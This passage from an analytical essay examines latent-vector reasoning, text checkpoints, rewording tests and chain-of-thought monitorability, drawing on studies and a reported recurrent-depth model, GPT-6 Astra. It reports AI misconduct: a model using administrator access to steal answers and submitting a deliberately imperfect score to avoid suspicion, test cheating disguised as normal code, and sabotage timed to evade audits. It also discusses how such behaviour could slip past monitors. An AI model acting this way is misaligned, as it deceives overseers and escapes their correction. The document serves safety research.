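With the decoder, training also stayed stable at 8 and 16 latent steps, where Coconut alone collapsed. Making the vectors readable improved accuracy here, which counts against the assumption that legibility always reduces performance. CODI, whose training already gives the vectors more guidance, gained less, with improvements of 0.6 points on GPT-2 and 3.0 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. These results all come from short arithmetic problems with known solutions to train on, and nobody has a worked solution for each step of a month-long research project.

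The decoder learned to write the steps of standard solutions generated by GPT-4, so on a new problem it will tend to write a sensible-looking step whether or not the model took it. This is a weakness for oversight that the accuracy figures don't show. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) found that text recovered from latent steps helped a trained monitor on mathematics but not on question answering.

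*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes PLaT, a system that keeps its decoder in use. One network, the Planner, turns a question into a chain of vectors. A separate Decoder turns each vector into up to eight tokens without seeing the question or the text it has already produced, and its text never returns to the Planner. The readouts are more than commentary in one respect, because the Decoder also produces the final answer, and a single training loss covers the answer and the steps.

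This separation makes PLaT less accurate. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama on school mathematics, it solved 36% of problems in one attempt, compared with 50% for written reasoning and 55% for CODI. With 128 attempts per problem, PLaT got at least one right answer on 81% of problems, compared with 72% for CODI and 93% for written reasoning. On a set of competition problems, after training on longer solutions, PLaT solved 2.5% in one attempt and written reasoning solved 16.2%.

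Repeated attempts work because one vector can produce several texts. When Wang and colleagues sampled ten readouts from the same vector, they got 4.6 different ones on average, and a judge found 4.3 of them compatible with a correct solution. This variety is useful for generating candidates, but it can mislead an auditor, who would normally read one sample and take it for the plan. PLaT's developers call its usefulness for auditing unverified, because a fluent readout can be wrong or can misdescribe the computation behind the answer.

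VITAL, the system in Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, lets the model choose when to write. After each step, a small added network computes a probability $g_t$. If it reaches a threshold $\tau$, the model writes a token, and otherwise it feeds its hidden state back:

$$h_{t+1}^{(0)} = \begin{cases} E(x_{t+1}) & \text{if } g_t \geq \tau, \\ h_t^{(L)} & \text{if } g_t < \tau. \end{cases}$$

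To make training examples for VITAL, Zhou and colleagues took written solutions, kept the 20% of tokens in each step that another model rated most important, and replaced every run of other tokens with a single latent step. VITAL's average accuracy was higher than that of purely latent methods, by 9.6% in relative terms on GPT-2 and 5.1% on a Llama model, with reasoning of similar length, so a few exact words evidently help a model that otherwise computes in vectors. Keeping the important tokens worked better than keeping random ones.

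A reader gets much less from this design because the written tokens are fragments, and the latent steps between them stay in the sequence, so the hidden state never has to pass through the words. The model also controls how many latent steps it takes between written tokens, and its reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and short reasoning but not text that readers can understand. It would be safer for software to force a checkpoint after a fixed number of steps.

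### What a checkpoint allows, and what it costs

An overseer can intervene at a text-only checkpoint. Software can withhold an agent's tools until a person or a monitor has read the latest text. If the work goes wrong, the developer can return to the last good checkpoint, correct a line, and continue. An auditor can run the next stretch 20 times from the same text and see how often the model does something alarming. In each run, the model's behaviour follows from that text, its weights and whatever files it can open.

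A different model can also take over partway through. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted a model's written reasoning 30% of the way through and had another model finish it. The 32-billion-parameter QwQ usually got the right answer on 97% of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had started, and on 99% of those it had started itself. High scores were to be expected, since the researchers had chosen problems that every model could solve from scratch, but the result does show that another model's unfinished reasoning did not hinder QwQ much.

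With report checkpoints, the overseer can still stop the model, but returning it to an earlier point requires saved vectors. If the text is never fed back into the model, correcting a line of it has no effect on what the model does next.

The price of all this rises as the interval shrinks. For 1,000 latent steps and 50-token checkpoints, leaving aside the pass that begins each text, the figures are:

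| Latent steps between checkpoints | Unread depth | Tokens written | Share of sequential passes spent writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,160 | 50,000 | 98% |
| 10 | 51,600 | 5,000 | 83% |
| 100 | 516,000 | 500 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 5.16 million | 50 | 5% |

Whether the model saves time depends on how much writing each latent step replaces. On school mathematics, Coconut needed about 8 steps where written reasoning took 25 tokens, or roughly three tokens per step. At that rate, ten latent steps replace about 31 tokens, but adding a 50-token checkpoint brings the total to 60, nearly twice as many as writing everything out. The scheme breaks even at about 24 latent steps per checkpoint, where the unread depth is around 124,000. An interval of ten would save time only if checkpoints were about 20 tokens or fewer, or if each latent step replaced much more writing than Coconut's.

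Short checkpoints can also lose content. If the hidden state contains five candidate routes through a problem, the text must list them all or drop some. A strict token limit also encourages dense writing, though reasoning can become dense without one. Anthropic describes the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

### A decision that fits between two checkpoints

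Some harmful choices need hardly any reasoning. A coding agent writing a login page can decide to leave out a security check, and how to make the omission look accidental, well within ten passes and before the next checkpoint. If software holds back the code until someone has reviewed it, the reviewer can still find the flaw, but the checkpoint text may not show that it was deliberate.

The 830-bit limit doesn't help here either, because the weights are the same in every stretch. A model inclined to sabotage can read "write the payment module next" and reach the same decision again without a reminder from an earlier stretch. The limit does restrict plans that build on earlier results. If an agent discovers in one stretch that a log would expose it, and needs that fact five stretches later, it must write the fact down or discover it again.

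Training could lead models to make more of their decisions in unwritten reasoning. Redwood expects ordinary development to put some pressure on models not to express bad intentions visibly, and expects this pressure to do more damage when a model can reason at length without writing. A developer who penalised suspicious checkpoints would reward models that made such decisions before writing the checkpoint.

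### Text that is true and leaves something out

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, contains an example of what a true account could omit. In one evaluation, the model had to train a predictor and submit its predictions. It used administrator access to find the correct answers and fitted its predictions to them. One version had an error of almost zero, but the model submitted another with an error of 0.89 because a perfect score might make a human reviewer suspect cheating.

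Anthropic knows about this because the model wrote down its deliberation as it went. If that deliberation had taken place in vectors, a 50-token checkpoint could have read "Fitted one set of weights per channel. Error 0.89, well under the threshold. Submitting." Every word would be true, but a reader would not know that the model had stolen the answers.

In a text-only design, the model can't later use what it leaves out of the checkpoint. An agent that still needed the location of the answer file would have to write it down or search for it again. It would no longer need its motive for choosing 0.89 once it had submitted its predictions, so it could leave that out without affecting its later work. A text-only checkpoint therefore contains everything that later reasoning inherits from earlier reasoning, apart from what the model has left in files, but it may contain very little of what the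 earlier reasoning was about. In a report design, the model can leave anything out of the checkpoint and still use it.

### Text that only repackages the hidden state

A system could follow the text-only procedure exactly and still reason in vectors. Redwood's autoencoder loop would do this if software deleted all the vectors at each step, because the loop writes each hidden state as a block of text long enough to rebuild the state almost perfectly for the next step.

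Redwood notes that in practice the company could remove the writing and reading as a "performance optimization" without changing the system's behavior. The text might begin as reasonable English guesses at what the model was thinking. But training rewards text from which a vector can be rebuilt, so Redwood thinks the text could easily become an arbitrary encoding.

A length limit prevents a checkpoint from encoding a perfect copy of the hidden state. A hidden state of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 131,072 bits, which would need about 7,900 tokens. Fifty tokens can carry only 0.6% of that. But a short checkpoint could still encode part of the hidden state. Models seem to need only a small part of what their hidden states can hold, so a few hundred bits of arbitrary encoding might be enough.

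It therefore matters how the writer was trained. SIM-CoT's decoder also connects vectors to text, but its training adjusts the vectors to fit a worked solution in ordinary notation, whereas Redwood's loop adjusts the words to fit the vectors. A reader might not be able to tell the two methods apart from the finished transcripts alone.

### Rewording the text

Rewording each checkpoint would test whether the model relies on the meaning of the text. A second model rewrites the checkpoint, the first model continues from the rewritten version, and the researchers compare its performance with that of normal runs. Redwood suggests that a stricter rewriter could also replace details that make no sense to a reader, such as a 20-digit number that nothing in the context explains.

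Text-only checkpoints suit the rewording test well. Rewording normally takes a lot of extra compute because software must discard the cache and process the text again, which is one reason Redwood doubts that companies would do it routinely. A text-only design already does this at every checkpoint, so the test adds only the compute needed to run the rewriter. The test is useless for a report design like PLaT. Its text never returns to the Planner, so rewording can't affect the answer, and the system would pass even if the text were unrelated to its reasoning.

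Von Recum and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on ordinary written reasoning. They took nine open models and 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved, cut the reasoning off at five points, and altered it in one of seven ways. The model then finished the reasoning eight times, and they counted a problem as solved if at least five attempts were right. The alterations included random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false fact and a wrong step. Models usually recovered from all of these, often by writing something like "Wait, that's not quite right." The most consistent drop in accuracy came from rewording all the reasoning so far, a change that was supposed to be harmless.

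The researchers traced the drop to a lack of doubt. About 15% of sentences in normal reasoning expressed doubt about what came before, compared with only 7% in the reworded text. When the models continued from the reworded text, they expressed doubt in about 8% of sentences, and several models' reasoning became about 60% shorter. On logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after the reworded text improved results by up to 3 percentage points.

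A drop in performance after rewording therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model was using its words in some private way. In this case, the rewording had removed phrases like "let me check", which anyone can understand but a careless rewriter treats as padding. Even so, accuracy generally remained high.

Anthropic ran a different version of the test for Mythos Preview. It had Claude Sonnet 4 reword 9,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning from an earlier stage of the model's training, then trained one copy of the untuned base model on the originals and another on the reworded versions. The two copies did about equally well on an internal mathematics benchmark. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, both solved about 86% of problems, compared with 16% with empty reasoning. The reasoning clearly helped a great deal, and rewording it removed almost none of the benefit.

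The two results are compatible, because Anthropic's models had a chance to adapt to the reworded style and those of von Recum and colleagues did not. But Anthropic's experiment doesn't show that the finished model could continue from a reworded version of its own half-finished reasoning, as a checkpoint would require. It also covered only mathematics without tools. Anthropic adds that passing the test doesn't mean Mythos Preview always writes down the information a monitor would look for.

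Passing the rewording test has other limits. A weak rewriter may miss hidden content, and a strong one, perhaps a copy of the model under test, might cooperate with the model. A model could also use a code that survives rewording. And because the test measures average performance, it is better at detecting repeated behavior than single acts. Redwood gives the example of an AI that has to think carefully to sabotage a research paper and must sabotage many papers to do real harm. Comparing a sample of normal runs with reworded ones might expose that AI, but if a model misbehaved only once, when the stakes were highest, the sample would probably not include that run.

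## What readers of written reasoning can detect

A rewording test can show that a model relies on the meaning of its text, but even text the model relies on completely could omit what an overseer wants to know. The value of checkpoints therefore depends on how often a reader can find signs of a particular behaviour in them. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from ordinary chains of thought, although one study directly compares written reasoning with latent reasoning.

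### Monitorability and faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. It is monitorable for a property of the model's behaviour if a monitor can detect that property by reading the chain of thought. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a post by OpenAI researchers, illustrates the difference with long multiplication. A model that knows that 2 × 2 = 4 may use this fact without writing it down. Its chain of thought is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that also knows the fact can follow the working.

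Monitoring fails if the text lacks the relevant information or if the monitor can't understand it. OpenAI cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitoring, because a monitor doesn't need complete faithfulness, which may be impossible to measure anyway. That seems a sensible choice for a safety measure, but monitorability is always relative to a particular property, so a good result on cheating in code is weak evidence that a monitor can detect flattery. A fully faithful text would also reveal problems nobody had thought to test for.

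### Necessity and propensity

The July 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons to expect written reasoning to be informative. Transformers need the text as working memory on hard tasks (necessity), and models tend to think out loud even when the task doesn't require it (propensity). Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack", and one that obeyed instructions planted on a web page wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

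Because reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, the reasoning can contain intentions that training would penalise in an output.

A model's need to write out its reasoning on hard tasks is a firmer basis for a safety argument than its tendency to do so, because the need follows from the architecture. But this need guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part might be short enough to leave out. The argument must also assume that people can understand the text, which depends on the habits models pick up from human writing. The tendency to write out reasoning covers more cases but could disappear with a change in training. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much each has contributed to the successes of monitoring so far.

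Later experiments support both. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Ariel, Hadad and colleagues told 29 open models to answer without showing any working, but the models answered at length anyway a third of the time. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested models that must decide in a single forward pass. These models did nearly as well as they could on decisions that needed no intermediate steps, but were 21 to 38 points less accurate on decisions that did. Starting from a model trained to reason didn't help. At 4 billion parameters, it lowered accuracy on one set of problems from 70% to 50%, apparently because such a model uses its reasoning skills only when it writes.

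*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks, so a task that forces a model to write more isn't necessarily easier to monitor.

### Scoring a monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the largest set of tests so far, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In others, the problem has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and the monitor must identify which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor must judge a property of the output that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

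The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and cheats on 40 of them. A monitor flags 30 of the 40 cheats, a true positive rate of 0.75. It also flags 8 of the 160 honest answers, so its true negative rate is 152/160 = 0.95. Its score is the product of the two rates, 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.71. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 80% of the answers correctly, but it would score 0 × 1 = 0. Flagging every answer also scores 0, and deciding by coin toss scores about 0.25.

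The score gives equal weight to the two kinds of error and doesn't account for how common cheating is. If only one answer in 1,000 were a cheat, the monitor in the example would raise about 67 false alarms for every cheat it caught. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if it is easy to have the model try again after a flag.

Tests with hints are also hard to interpret because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. OpenAI therefore runs each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, and estimates the hint's effect from the difference in how often the hinted answer appears. If a hint has no effect, the estimate will still be positive about half the time by chance, which lowers the monitor's score for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist.

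Guan and colleagues corrected this in April 2026 by using 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect was real and the other 40% to calculate the score. The correction removed an apparent decline in monitors' ability to detect deliberate underperformance late in a large training run. By then, too few problems showed a real effect to measure detection.

### Paying for easier monitoring

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. But monitors did very badly on at least one test, Scruples, which measures whether the reasoning reveals that a model is adjusting its moral judgements to please the user.

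OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then hardly changed, but two runs can't show what happens with much more training.

The most useful result for checkpoint designs is OpenAI's finding that, in general, a small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI tested a series of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of 100. It trained each one on mathematics, science and programming by reinforcement learning, then ran it at several levels of reasoning effort. The small model used more computation per answer, and in some comparisons it did slightly worse on the tasks. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax.

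A larger model does more computation between one token and the next, and so does a model that takes several latent steps between checkpoints. By analogy, a model should be easier to monitor, at the same level of ability, if it takes fewer latent steps between checkpoints and writes more text. Nobody has tested this with latent steps. OpenAI also trained each size only once, and its medium-sized model didn't fit the trend well.

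Asking a model about its answer afterwards also produces more text, and takes less computation. OpenAI's researchers asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while the original reasoning was still in context. This helped monitors most when the model had first reasoned briefly. Most of the useful information was in the new reasoning the model wrote before it replied, and monitors that saw only the reply gained less. In a system with text-only checkpoints, software would have to ask such questions before it deleted the hidden state.

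### Written and latent reasoning compared

Ferreira and colleagues (August 2026) ran the closest test of what readable steps add. They used four versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and the other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in six vectors. The behaviour to detect was reliance on a hint. For example, a problem might end with "I think the answer is 193 but I'm curious to hear what you think."

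Ferreira and colleagues used only correct hints because a monitor could detect reliance on a wrong one simply by comparing it with the model's answer. A model that repeats a wrong answer has almost certainly taken it from the user, but it might have found a correct answer itself. The researchers counted an answer as relying on the hint only if the model gave a different answer without it.

The original models didn't use the hints consistently. CODI's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four models to exploit hints, and saved versions that relied on them to different degrees. After training, every model got more than 93% of hinted problems right, and accuracy without hints had fallen by no more than 2.4 points.

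They then trained monitors to detect when an answer relied on the hint. They measured each monitor by the probability that it scores an answer that relied on the hint higher than one that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some monitors read the model's text, some also received words that the logit lens recovered from the vectors, and some were probes that read the hidden states at the answer.

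| Model | Maths: its text | Maths: text and logit lens | Maths: probe | Questions: its text | Questions: text and logit lens | Questions: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.87 | – | 0.91 | 0.71 | – | 0.94 |
| Written reasoning | 0.92 | – | 0.91 | 0.68 | – | 0.81 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The text monitors had the most evidence in mathematics, because when the model used the hint, its written reasoning often contradicted its answer. In one case the model calculated "16/20*100=80" and then answered 60. The last written result contradicted the answer in 79% of the cases where the model had relied on the hint, and in 4% of the others. Such reasoning is unfaithful because the answer didn't come from it, and that mismatch made it easy to monitor.

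The other task used everyday questions with several possible answers, such as what a lot of new business is likely to cause. The model could write plausible support for whatever answer the user had suggested. Its reasoning left out the chosen answer in only 26% of the cases where it relied on the hint, compared with 7% of the others. The monitor did no better than it did with a model that wrote no reasoning. When Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with reasoning from random other examples, which created a mismatch, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

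SIM-CoT's own decoder added little. On the everyday questions, it produced almost the same phrase, beginning with "People", for every vector. On a problem about newspaper deliveries, it produced "1980-198=1710", a false equation unrelated to the problem, and the model then gave the hinted answer. An overseer would learn very little from a report checkpoint of this kind.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model writes down its reasoning. The table supports this for monitors trained on the behaviour being monitored. But part of these monitors' success may have little to do with reasoning. In mathematics, a monitor reached 0.87 on a model that wrote only an answer. The monitor had presumably learned which problems were too hard for the model, which solved only a quarter of the problems without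 a hint.

All the monitors in the table also needed labelled examples, which the researchers had to produce by running each problem with and without the hint. Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model, scored 0.88 on written mathematical reasoning without such training, but only 0.67 on the everyday questions. The clearest advantage of readable steps was that a model could monitor them without labelled examples, because an overseer doesn't usually have examples of a misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

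Trained monitors were also less reliable on unfamiliar material. On a different set of mathematics problems, no score fell by more than 0.10. On different everyday questions, the score of the probe on CODI fell from 0.91 to 0.74, and that of the probe on SIM-CoT fell from 0.78 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. For the model with written reasoning, the probe's score fell from 0.81 to 0.76 and the text monitor's from 0.68 to 0.64.

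The study covers small models, very short latent reasoning, and a habit the researchers had trained in. The vectors may also have mattered little on the everyday questions, where earlier work found that removing them didn't hurt accuracy. And the written mathematics consisted of bare formulas, so a model had no natural way to mention the user's suggestion, as a frontier model might. The results show that a few latent steps don't necessarily hide a behaviour from someone who can probe the model. They are much weaker evidence about thousands of latent steps, and no evidence about a model that alternates between vectors and text. Ferreira and colleagues suggest studying such hybrids, or training some of the vectors to help a monitor.

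### How much a model can do between checkpoints

The necessity argument fails for any task that a model can finish without writing out its reasoning. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated how long such tasks can be by having models answer easy mathematics problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, could solve half of the problems that would take a person about 3.5 minutes, and the length of problem that models could solve half the time had been doubling every nine months. The human times are Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long a typical entrant in the AIME competition would need.

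If the trend continued, the length $m$ months after December 2025 would be

$$T(m) = 3.5 \times 2^{m/9} \text{ minutes},$$

or about 9 minutes a year later and 22 minutes after two years.

These figures apply to a single pass, the interval in an ordinary chain of thought. A model that takes ten latent steps between checkpoints could presumably do more, though nobody knows how much more. If, for illustration, the length grows in proportion to the number of passes, ten steps would have been equivalent to 35 minutes of human work at the end of 2025. To keep each unread stretch below 35 minutes, a developer would have to cut the interval to four steps a year later, and to a single step after two and a half years, when the model would be writing a token after every pass, as models do now. The exact numbers mean little, but if models keep getting better at unwritten reasoning, an interval that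 is safe for one generation will be too long for a later one.

A safety limit should also be stricter than these lengths suggest, because they describe tasks that a model completes half the time, and a plan that works one time in twenty could still do serious harm. On the other hand, school-competition mathematics may be easier to do in a single pass than planning a theft, since a plan has to respond to what happens along the way.

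Measuring what a model can do without writing is also difficult, because a model asked for a direct answer may still write out its reasoning. Ariel and colleagues found that nothing had prevented this in 16 of 20 published comparisons. In their own tests, they began the answer for the model and limited it to a few words. Under those conditions, the most accurate of their 36 models, a commercial one with its reasoning mode off, gained 16.0 points from a chain of thought, compared with 2.7 points when they had only asked for a direct answer. A test that doesn't prevent written reasoning can therefore make a model look far less dependent on its text than it is. Users can no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models, so results for these models depend on how researchers construct the direct answer.

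The trend seems to be continuing. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think GPT-6 Astra reasons less in visible text. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reports, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

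### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Developers could train models to keep thinking out loud rather than hope that they will. The obvious method is to reward a model when a monitor judges it correctly, but this has brought only limited and inconsistent gains. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead reward reasoning that helps to predict the model's own output, without using a monitor.

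For each prompt, the model writes $n$ chains of thought, each followed by an output. Write $p_{ik}$ for the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after chain $k$, and $\ell_i$ for the length of that output. The reward for chain $i$ compares its own output's probability with the average over all the chains:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{\ell_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n}.$$

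Suppose one of four chains of thought contains "I'll just return the values the tests expect". The program that follows has a probability of 0.5 after that chain and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.2, so the reward before dividing by length is $\log(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.92$. A chain such as "I'll solve this carefully" could come before any program. If the program is equally probable after all four chains, the reward is zero.

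A model could earn this reward by inventing a code, such as using a comma to mean cheating. To discourage that, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. They also concentrate the training on the least informative chains of reasoning.

The hardest test started with a 7-billion-parameter model that cheated on most programming tasks and had learned to hide the cheating from a monitor. The last column shows g-mean², calculated from the average rates.

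| Model | Cheating | Correct programs | Cheats caught | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| After training | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |
| Reward for longer reasoning instead | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.04 |
| Training without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |

The training reduced the share of all programs that were undetected cheats from 85% to about 17%. The longer-reasoning control wrote about as much text as the trained model but revealed almost nothing, so length doesn't explain the result. The version without the penalty has the highest score, but it wrote less than half as many correct programs and set off five times as many false alarms. This score alone is therefore not a good basis for choosing between models.

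Much of the improvement came from the model more often writing the kind of reasoning that would have led it to a correct program even before training. It cheated less often, and the remaining cheating was easier to see.

Anwar and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to use fewer tokens, then partly repaired the reasoning, which had become too brief. They measured the damage with a scale from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). A language model rates the text from 0 to 4 on how easily a person could follow it and on how completely it gives the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Shortening lowered the combined rating on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. Training for informative reasoning recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. It recovered 24% of the loss on competition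 mathematics, which the training hadn't included.

Training a model on ratings of its written reasoning may improve only how the reasoning looks. A rater who sees a clear and complete argument can't tell whether the model followed it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewarding a model for safe-looking answers can also make its reasoning look safe, even when the monitor that assigns the reward has no access to the reasoning.

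Anwar and colleagues checked for several versions of this problem. Removing sentences that merely copied the final answer hardly changed the results. In the programming tests, before training, the model often described a general solution but wrote a program that worked only for the given tests. After training, its description more often matched the program. They also cut chains of thought short to see whether the missing text affected the outcome. It mattered more after training than before, both in the programming tests and for a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects.

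On three sets of harmful requests, however, the text influenced the answer no more than before, although monitors could predict the answer better. On one set, a monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64% to 75% while the reasoning became shorter. The text had become more consistent with the answers, and the model less often planned to comply and then gave a safe answer. This helps monitors, but it doesn't show that the model had come to rely on its text.

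The method rewards information about what a model will do, but not necessarily about why. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, shows that monitoring works only if the reasoning shares information with the output, but that this is not enough. When Mythos Preview fitted its predictions to stolen answers, a note that it would submit the version with an error of 0.89 would have predicted the submission almost perfectly. The reward would give the model little reason to add where the numbers came from.

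## GPT-6 Astra, a deployed model reported to loop internally

In recurrent depth, a model runs some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. Until September 2026, the evidence on this technique came from research models that few people used. On 1 September, two days before OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development" said that OpenAI was using recurrent depth. Looping is commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model.

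Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who had estimated how much mathematics models can do in a single pass, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) wrote that OpenAI was about to cross a safety redline, while granting that monitoring written reasoning is imperfect. A few days earlier, Marcus had argued that better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion in July.

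### A factor of two

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied almost at once. He wrote that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

If the figure is right, Astra can do at most about twice as many sequential steps as GPT-4 before it has to write something down. Longer reasoning still has to go through text. A model that reasoned in vectors for 1,000 steps would multiply its depth by about 1,000, so Astra is much closer to an ordinary model than to the neuralese models in the forecasts.

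A doubling since GPT-4 isn't even unusual. Redwood Research projects that the depth of ordinary models will grow by about 22% a year, and GPT-4 came out three and a half years before Astra. Since

$$1.22^{3.5} \approx 2.0,$$

a developer who had simply kept stacking layers at that rate would have reached about the same depth with no loop at all, and probably nobody would have called the result neuralese.

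GPT-4's design is secret, and the meaning of the figure also depends on what Pachocki counted. If he meant the number of layers Astra runs for each token, the figure doesn't show whether Astra's loops share a key-value cache, which would let an unread chain of computation continue from one token to the next. The figure would show this if he meant the length of the longest such chain.

Pachocki's reply did not fully satisfy Greenblatt. According to Hashim, some people regard any step that might weaken monitoring as "crossing the Rubicon", because they want a norm that no company ever gives up monitorability for performance. Such a norm is easy to state and check. Once a leading company has accepted a loop because it improves performance, it is hard to say why two times GPT-4's depth is acceptable and four times isn't. Loops are also easier to add than layers, since they reuse weights the model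 already has, and competitors have the same incentive to use them. So one can accept Pachocki's figure and still think the decision was bad, because the disagreement is mostly about what OpenAI and its rivals will do next.

OpenAI was in an awkward position. Constantin points out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how well others can monitor their models, and that he has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. Constantin adds that under the EU's code of practice, developers file such a report with the AI Office.

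### Less monitorable

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with the model on 3 September 2026, reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought.

OpenAI used the suite of evaluations it had introduced in 2025, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. For most lengths of reasoning, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol, both when it read only the chain of thought and when it saw reasoning and actions together. When it saw only actions, it did better on Astra, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in one sabotage test, the monitor did better because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done, though OpenAI notes that Astra was trying just as hard.

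Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes less, and quite often writes nothing or almost nothing before it acts. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, much of the gap closed, except on two tests. In one, a patient's opinion in the prompt could sway the model's answer to a health question. Astra's answers shifted with the opinion, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In a set of programming tasks that invite cheating, Astra also tended to describe its workaround as normal code organisation, while Sol more openly called it a way round the rules. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, though it says the wording is consistent with more motivated reasoning.

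OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to have "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". The 2025 position paper gave this propensity and necessity as its two reasons for expecting written reasoning to be informative, and both had weakened in one generation.

Astra's lessened need to reason in text is clearest when OpenAI prevents it from doing so. Astra could then do far more than earlier models, even on tasks where it must immediately answer with a number and so can't write out its working in the answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can do this way has grown about tenfold. The institute cautioned that this estimate might be too high if similar problems had appeared in Astra's training data. OpenAI says it has no plans to offer customers a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

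OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its own chain of thought. The test pairs ordinary exam questions with instructions such as to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain relevant words. A low score is good for oversight, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. By March 2026, OpenAI had tested 13 reasoning models, and none complied more than 15.4% of the time. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

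When told to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem, GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether it had to comply. Astra alternated the letters and got the right answer. When told not to think about a trivia question at all, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. It could write about anything because the question needed no written reasoning.

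Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. Monitors that could also see its actions did much better than those that read only its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside text about something else, so the danger may be limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. Schulz made the same two-step argument for monitoring in general. But the set of such tasks had just grown a great deal.

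### Better behaved

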